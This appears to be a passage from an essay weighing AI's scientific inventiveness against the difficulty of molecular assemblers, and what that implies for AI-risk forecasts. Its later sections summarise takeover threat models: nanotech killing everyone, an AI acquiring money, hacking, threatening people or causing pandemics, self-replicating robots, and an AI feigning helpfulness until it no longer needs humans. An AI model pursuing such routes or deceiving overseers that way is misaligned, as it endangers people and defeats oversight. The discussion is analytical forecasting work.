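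The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs they discuss don't. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but insight matters less in engineering. A tool that places carbon atoms correctly is useful even if nobody understands why it works, although it will be harder to repair.

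Other results vary in how inventive they were. For the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about covering networks with loops, Scientific American reported that an AI had combined methods people had already tried and "squeeze[d] a bit more out of them". In August, Claude made progress on the distribution of primes. James Maynard of Oxford said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". A third result is closer to de Mestral's use of burrs. Everyone who had worked on a 60-year-old problem began with the same standard moves. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Terence Tao explains that a language model instead used a formula well known in neighbouring fields, which no one had thought of applying there.

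The best evidence that an AI can supply the ideas without much human help comes from Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song. In November they published a method that computer scientists had wanted for decades. It finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. The three wrote, as Aaronson reports, that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, and named the model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked and simplified the argument.

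So it is no longer credible that AI never invents, at least in mathematics, but it does not invent reliably. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model behind the October manuscripts had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and made progress on 372, or 9 percent. That is a remarkably high rate for open problems, but it means the model would usually not have solved a particular problem that someone needed solved.

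AI also seems limited in the kind of invention it can do. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had good reason to praise the company's model, as saying that it "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity, thinks that the VP ≠ VNP proof offers no technique strong enough to settle whether P equals NP, the best-known problem in computer science, and that a solution is still far out of reach for people and machines.

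### Outside mathematics

The strongest result in physics comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and several answers that graders had marked wrong turned out to be right because the human solutions contained errors. But every problem was well defined and had a definite answer within existing theory, so an AI that cannot invent could in principle score just as well. The result is encouraging for the parts of the assembler problem that need calculation, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

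In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the work by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

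The same model produced the main ideas for the network algorithm, so a general inability to have ideas can't explain its failures. A more likely explanation is that the network problem had a precise statement and a proof that people could check, while Epoch AI's tasks required the model to judge for itself whether an idea was any good. A habit of settling for the first attempt does little damage when a checker rejects bad attempts and the model has to try again, but much more without a checker. This explanation is an inference from two very different tests, and Epoch AI's grading reflects one employer's taste, but it fits the wider pattern fairly well.

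METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for that wider pattern in August 2026. For *How much has discovery accelerated?*, it collected records of discoveries over time and checked whether their pace had changed around the start of the year. The pace rose sharply for software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 by early August, compared with six in all of 2025, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. The evidence was weaker in mathematics, because AI had helped solve only three problems from the well-known lists METR examined. The October manuscripts came two months later.

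Surprisingly, METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven measures of optimisation it followed, which included the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best proved limit on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. A computer can easily check most improvements of this kind, so easy checking helps AI make discoveries but isn't enough. METR suggests that people may have spent less money on these problems, that laboratories may be keeping their results secret, or that the problems may be harder for language models.

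### AI in the laboratory

Chemistry has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A chemist has to run the reaction and then work out what it made, and AI systems have begun to help with both.

In December 2025 OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio reported an experiment with a routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. GPT-5 proposed changes, people tested them in the lab, and the model used the results to propose more. The final version yielded 79 times as many verified copies from the same amount of DNA. One change added two proteins, one that keeps single strands of DNA from tangling and one that pairs each strand with its match. Biologists already knew both proteins, but the companies say the combination was new to this procedure. If so, it was a modest invention of roughly the same kind as the inverted-mode microscope.

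A second experiment, with Ginkgo Bioworks in February 2026, removed most of the human labour. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making protein without living cells, and an automated laboratory ran them on 580 plates over six rounds. The cost of making a test protein fell by 40 percent. This was mainly a search among recipes, and it worked because one plate can hold hundreds of reactions.

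Both projects could easily judge success by counting colonies of bacteria or measuring the amount of a glowing protein. An earlier project, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab, had no such easy test and made compounds faster than anyone could reliably identify them. In 2023 it reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had misread X-ray measurements, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones in which different elements share the same sites at random.

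AI-run microscopes are closer to what an assembler needs. In 2025 Adam Foster's group at Aalto University in Finland reported a system that runs a scanning tunnelling microscope by itself to break bromine atoms off molecules on gold. One neural network interprets the images, and another learns by trial and error where to put the tip and what voltage and current to use. The system worked on hundreds of molecules. The Ottawa team does something very similar when it knocks the iodine off its tools, so an AI could plausibly take over that step now. However, the Aalto system does not press molecules together to place carbon, and people chose the reaction it had to learn.

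Microscopes have been harder for language models to operate. A group at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi connected several models to an atomic force microscope and tested them on 100 tasks, from planning a measurement to analysing it. The group reported in 2025 that the models struggled with basic operations and sometimes departed from their instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly even though it was excellent at answering written questions about materials. Those models date from 2024, and today's would surely score higher. The more lasting lesson is that a test of knowledge doesn't show how well a model can run an instrument.

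### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

Search by AI depends on many quick attempts, most of which fail. In one example that readers gave Demski, a Google DeepMind system generated millions of programs, and a few of them produced a record-breaking arrangement of points. A microscope is too slow for this. If one attempt at placing carbon takes ten minutes, including the images before and after, a million attempts would take 19 years. Ginkgo ran its reactions side by side, but a microscope has one tip, and running many at once is one of the missing steps.

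Tests of molecular tools also give less definite answers than Lean, which either accepts a proof or rejects it. A tool's success rate has to be measured over many trials. Telling a tool that works 93 percent of the time from one that works 97 percent of the time takes about 460 trials of each. The minimal assembler needs an error rate below one in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million trials without a mistake, or 570 years at one trial a minute. In practice, nobody could confirm such a rate until there were machines fast enough to test themselves, so an AI would have to rely on theory for much longer than a mathematician relies on an unchecked proof.

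Screening tools by simulation reduces the number of trials, but simulated chemistry is a much less reliable check than Lean. An AI that searches hard for high-scoring designs will tend to find ones that score well because of errors in the score, so the more it searches, the more real experiments it needs to catch them.

The mathematical successes also started from problems that someone had already stated, an advantage no laboratory can supply. Riemann, Valiant and Khot had each written down exactly what a solution would have to prove, years or decades before an AI found one. The first half of an assembler project has problems of this kind, such as finding a tool that releases its carbon on diamond at room temperature. For the machines between a soft protein printer and a stiff diamond-building arm, no one has written down a test of whether a design is any good. An AI would have to pose those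 problems before it could solve them, and the results of 2025 and 2026 provide very little evidence of how well it would do.

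## What the argument implies for forecasts about AI

People who argue about advanced AI often use assemblers as a measure of what a very capable system could do. The best-known example is *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky lists 43 reasons to expect that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI could soon do without human industry, and uses nanotechnology as his concrete example. In his scenario, the AI gets people to put together a crude biological machine without knowing what they are making. That machine builds better ones, which spread unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

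Because researchers have worked out in some detail what molecular machines could do within known physics, Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do at least that much.

The detailed work supports a lower bound on how well finished machines would perform. It gives much less evidence about how hard they are to develop, since *Nanosystems* describes the factory far more fully than any way of building the first one. Yudkowsky's story depends on both performance and ease of development. On difficulty, he mainly remarks that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding, and that he has heard this objection less since AlphaFold. That is a fair warning against calling things impossible, but no one has training data for molecular tools comparable to what AlphaFold had for proteins.

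Yudkowsky has since adjusted the example. He told titotal, the computational physicist who investigated the scenario in 2023, that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" machines, because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of a route to diamond. The broader claim is more likely to be true but is a weaker bound. As another reader told titotal, machines less stiff than Drexler's would fail more often and need constant repair, as cells do. A commenter on the essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* credits Yudkowsky's 2025 book with dropping exotic nanotechnology as a primary threat.

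*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology to show how far an AI's abilities would have to reach beyond its training. Developers can't let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, so one that succeeded would need abilities that carried over from very different tasks. Sceptics use nanotechnology as a test too, to argue that today's methods will fall short. One complained in an online discussion that enthusiasts for language models, when pressed, don't claim that a large enough model will create nanotechnology. The same sceptic thought a true superintelligence might make rapid progress on it, perhaps within a few years or a decade. So the two sides can agree that building assemblers would take something well beyond a language model, and still disagree about how soon it will exist.

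### Too hard to be a threat?

titotal argued that assemblers would be a poor choice of weapon for a hostile AI. The argument covers roughly the next decade and assumes no intelligence explosion, meaning no runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI. On that assumption, titotal expected modest help from AI. Faster programs would have let the old diamond project study more materials and publish a few more papers, and machine learning could help to sharpen microscope tips and position atoms. But people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment had failed. A program learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, while a laboratory might need days for one useful result.

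A robotic laboratory could remove some of these delays, but someone would have to build it first, without nanotechnology. titotal concluded that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they looked for it. Moriarty, whose own attempt with diamond had failed, told titotal that the world was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, since no one had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. The carbon-placing experiments of 2026 didn't change that, although they did make titotal's remark that depositing a single carbon pair had proved too hard out of date.

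The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the post had left out the case that matters, which was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years. titotal still thought they could not, and the two compared their estimates.

| | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material is possible | about 80% | 0–10% |
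| Some self-copying machine that outdoes natural microbes is possible in any material | about 95% | over 95% |
| What would limit the work | experimental data or computing power | experiments |
| Time to build an automated laboratory | under a year to a few years | probably more than a few years |

Kokotajlo and titotal meant different things in the second row. Kokotajlo had in mind a programmable, general-purpose machine, while titotal meant only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses. Kokotajlo guessed that the superintelligences had about a 50 percent chance of producing something like a very powerful nanofactory, and a 5 percent chance of making it from diamond-like material. He admitted that he had made up the 50 percent figure, and said that titotal seemed to be doing the same.

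Neither Kokotajlo nor titotal thought a shortage of ideas would be the main obstacle. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to produce brilliant insights easily, which left data and computing power as the likely limits. They disagreed mainly about laboratories. titotal pictured an AI working in secret, which would have to either hire people and work at their pace or build an automated laboratory without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo pictured an AI with a whole country working openly under its direction. titotal's argument is strong against the secret project but much weaker against the open one, where detection doesn't matter and money can buy many laboratories at once. However, an AI that already directs a country has most of the power that the nanotechnology was supposed to give it.

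### If AI can't invent

Even if assemblers need inventive science that AI can't do, people might still build them with AI's help. People could supply the few key ideas while AI did the searching, calculating and fault-finding. Inverted-mode STM is an example of how such a project might go, since a non-inventive AI could have done much of the ordinary work that followed the invention.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, predicted this general pattern in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expected early transformative systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that at first involved many people. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review written that spring, judged that he had been right. It reported that the first major advances in science and engineering were coming from people working closely with AI, rather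 than from a model told to build nanotechnology in one go. OpenAI's October manuscripts fit this pattern less well, although people still posed the problems.

The gain from such a partnership depends on how much of the work is invention. By titotal's guess, the project would take at least 60 years at the 2023 rate of research. If AI made everything except invention ten times faster, and invention accounts for a tenth of the time, 60 years would shrink to about 11. If invention accounts for half, the project would still take 33 years, 30 of them spent on human invention. Nobody knows the true share. AI might also help people invent faster by freeing them from routine work and quickly testing their ideas.

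An inability to invent might not last, either. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers the view that human-level AI will need a new approach as important as the language model. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The design behind language models dates from 2017, so the middle estimate for its successor is nine more years, with a 25 percent chance of three years or less. In the usual form of the rule, the chance of still waiting after t more years is

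9 / (9 + t)

which gives Alexander's 25 percent at three years. It also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years, which he doesn't mention. He uses the rule to show that a long delay isn't guaranteed, and it does show that, but it can't show that a delay is unlikely.

The results in mathematics are better evidence than the rule, because they suggest that AI has already begun to invent, at least where a computer can check the answer. A forecaster who assumes AI will never invent is therefore relying on a weak premise as well as a faulty inference. Dependence on human ideas would still slow the work and make a secret project harder, because the human inventors would have to know at least part of what they were working on.

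### Danger without assemblers

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists dangers besides nanotechnology. An AI would also reach a lethal threshold if it could build a smarter system on hijacked computers or manipulate people as if they were machinery, and neither ability requires an assembler. Kokotajlo remarked that if nanotechnology took a million superintelligences ten years or more to develop, they would probably have better ways of taking over by then.

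Christiano expects that by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would already have killed people "in more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research. He thinks a sudden takeover by AI is quite possible, but doubts that a single project would jump straight to molecular machines in an otherwise unchanged world.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes granted, for the sake of argument, that exotic nanotechnology is impossible, but argued that an AI could still acquire money, break into computers, and use payment, persuasion or threats to get people to do what it wanted, including causing pandemics. His opponent replied that the AI would be destroying what it needs to keep running. Power stations would stop within days or weeks without maintenance, and chips and robots depend on worldwide trade. An AI without nanotechnology would therefore have to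 automate much of the economy before it could do without people, which would take time and give people chances to catch it.

Byrnes replied with a much smaller starting point: a human-level AI on one chip, with its own solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could scavenge more chips and panels and build more robots from spare parts. The AI would have decades to work out how to make new chips, and could use methods too slow and simple for any business to tolerate. His opponent had assumed the AI needed the electricity grid, and conceded that an AI that didn't need it could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty. Byrnes's scenario relies on robots that can repair one another without human help, which no one has demonstrated. But such robots are much closer to existing machines than a molecular arm is, so ruling out assemblers does little to rule out his scenario.

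*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that robotic factories able to copy themselves would have much the same practical effect as nanotechnology. It cites an estimate by the engineer Carl Feynman that such factories could double in number about every five weeks, which would multiply them more than a thousandfold in a year. One reader guessed that an ordinary machine shop would need about five years to reproduce most of its own equipment, excluding the electronics. Doubling at that rate is growth of only 15 percent a year. Whether robots could substitute for assemblers depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

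Even fast robotic factories would be easier to notice than machines growing in a closet. Another reader of the essay pointed out that an AI relying on such factories would need mines, ships and the cooperation of investors and governments. People might then get two or three chances to correct a dangerous system, but they could waste those chances because the AI would have a strong reason to seem helpful until the factories could run without people.

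Slow nanotechnology therefore makes some kinds of catastrophe less likely without making AI safe. It counts most against Yudkowsky's story, in which everyone dies at once with no warning and the AI has no further use for human industry. It should also slightly lower confidence in the broader claim. One participant in the debate over titotal's post argued that if someone keeps giving the same example as the clearest case and it fails, the general claim should lose some credibility, even if other examples remain.

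Rapid change without catastrophe doesn't depend on assemblers either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, expects robots to replace human labour in factories and then build more factories and robots. It suggests that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how fast manufacturers already build both. Drexler has good reason to stress molecular machinery, but he largely agrees that it isn't essential. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," because he expects robotics, greater production capacity and automated research to have broadly similar implications.

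### If AI can invent

An AI's ability to invent would remove only one obstacle to building assemblers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the most detailed argument for expecting such an AI to overcome the others too. The paper forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can do the work of human researchers. It lists atomically precise manufacturing, its name for Drexler's technology, among the destructive technologies that could result. Assemblers could make useful things like medicines and computer chips, but they could also make large numbers of weapons, or self-copying machines with no natural enemies.

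The paper says we know some kinds of atomically precise manufacturing are possible because cells already do it, and it names synthetic biology as one route. Cells do show that the soft kind is possible, but they don't show that the paper's stated goal, a printer for almost any stable arrangement of atoms, is possible.

The paper calculates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's progress. Even its cautious projection for AI is a ten-million-fold increase. It allows for fields held back by experiments and equipment by assuming that they would need ten times as much thinking. That allowance is too simple for a field like this one, because more thinking cannot replace measurements that someone has to make.

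Forethought's better reply is that overall progress is an average. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of advances in a decade while medicine and particle physics stood still. That may be enough to defend the general forecast, but it doesn't help forecast assemblers, because molecular manufacturing could be one of the fields left behind.

If molecular manufacturing did instead speed up tenfold, titotal's minimum of 60 years would become six, and Hanson's range, counted from 2026, would become roughly 5 to 23 years. Cotra's forecast of a year or two would require a much larger speedup. Even if AI reduced thinking time to nothing, the project would still take as long as its laboratory work. Cutting 60 years to two would be possible only if laboratory work took up no more than about 3 percent of the original time, or if AI sped that up as well.

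With enough money, AI could speed up some of the experimental work by running many microscopes at once. A thousand microscopes could finish in a week the million attempts that would take one microscope 19 years. In about seven months, instead of 570 years, they could also confirm an error rate low enough for the minimal assembler. At a million dollars each, the microscopes would cost a billion dollars, a small fraction of what the US government has spent on its nanotechnology programme. Better planning would help too. Forethought expects AI to make thinking so abundant that it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing and analysing the best experiments.

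Money does less to speed up work that has to happen in sequence. A thousand microscopes can test a thousand tools at once, but they can't test the second generation of a machine before someone has built the first. Phoenix expected to need about 60 successive versions to get from one fabricator to a full factory. An AI might find each fault in an hour, but it would still have to build the next version and run it. Computing power may also limit progress. One reader of *If Drexler Is Wrong* suggested that the first superhuman AIs, running on conventional chips, might not be clever enough to design nanotechnology until people had built far more computing hardware, which could take many years.

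Ben Snodin, who keeps a database of work on the risks of advanced nanotechnology, sensibly replied to titotal that assemblers would probably come relatively late in a world transformed by AI, but might still arrive quite soon in calendar time if everything sped up enough.

Epoch AI wants forecasters to replace such judgements with engineering studies, in which they would define one technology precisely, state what AI labour is available, and estimate the time or resources needed. The assumptions about AI might include the number of workers, how fast they think, how much computing power each one uses and what physical equipment they control. Changing those assumptions would show which ones matter. Epoch AI knows of only one public study of this kind, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robots and found that it could double in weeks.

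Epoch AI answers the objection that no one can model a superintelligence by arguing that forecasters don't need to. If a study showed that a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs surely could too. If it showed that the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, that would not settle what a superintelligence could do, but the debate could focus on the specific step that stopped them. Epoch AI also cites successes of this kind of analysis, such as Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, made about 19 years early, and admits that it picked these examples to support its case.

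For assemblers, enough is known about the early stages to begin such a study. There are published yields for carbon placement, a list of the tools needed for diamond, and reasonable guesses about the cost and speed of microscopes. A study could estimate how long a thousand automated microscopes would take to repeat the silicon results on diamond and build a first solid part. It could not do the same for the machines between a soft protein printer and a diamond-building arm, because no one has described them. The most useful study would start by trying to design one of these machines.
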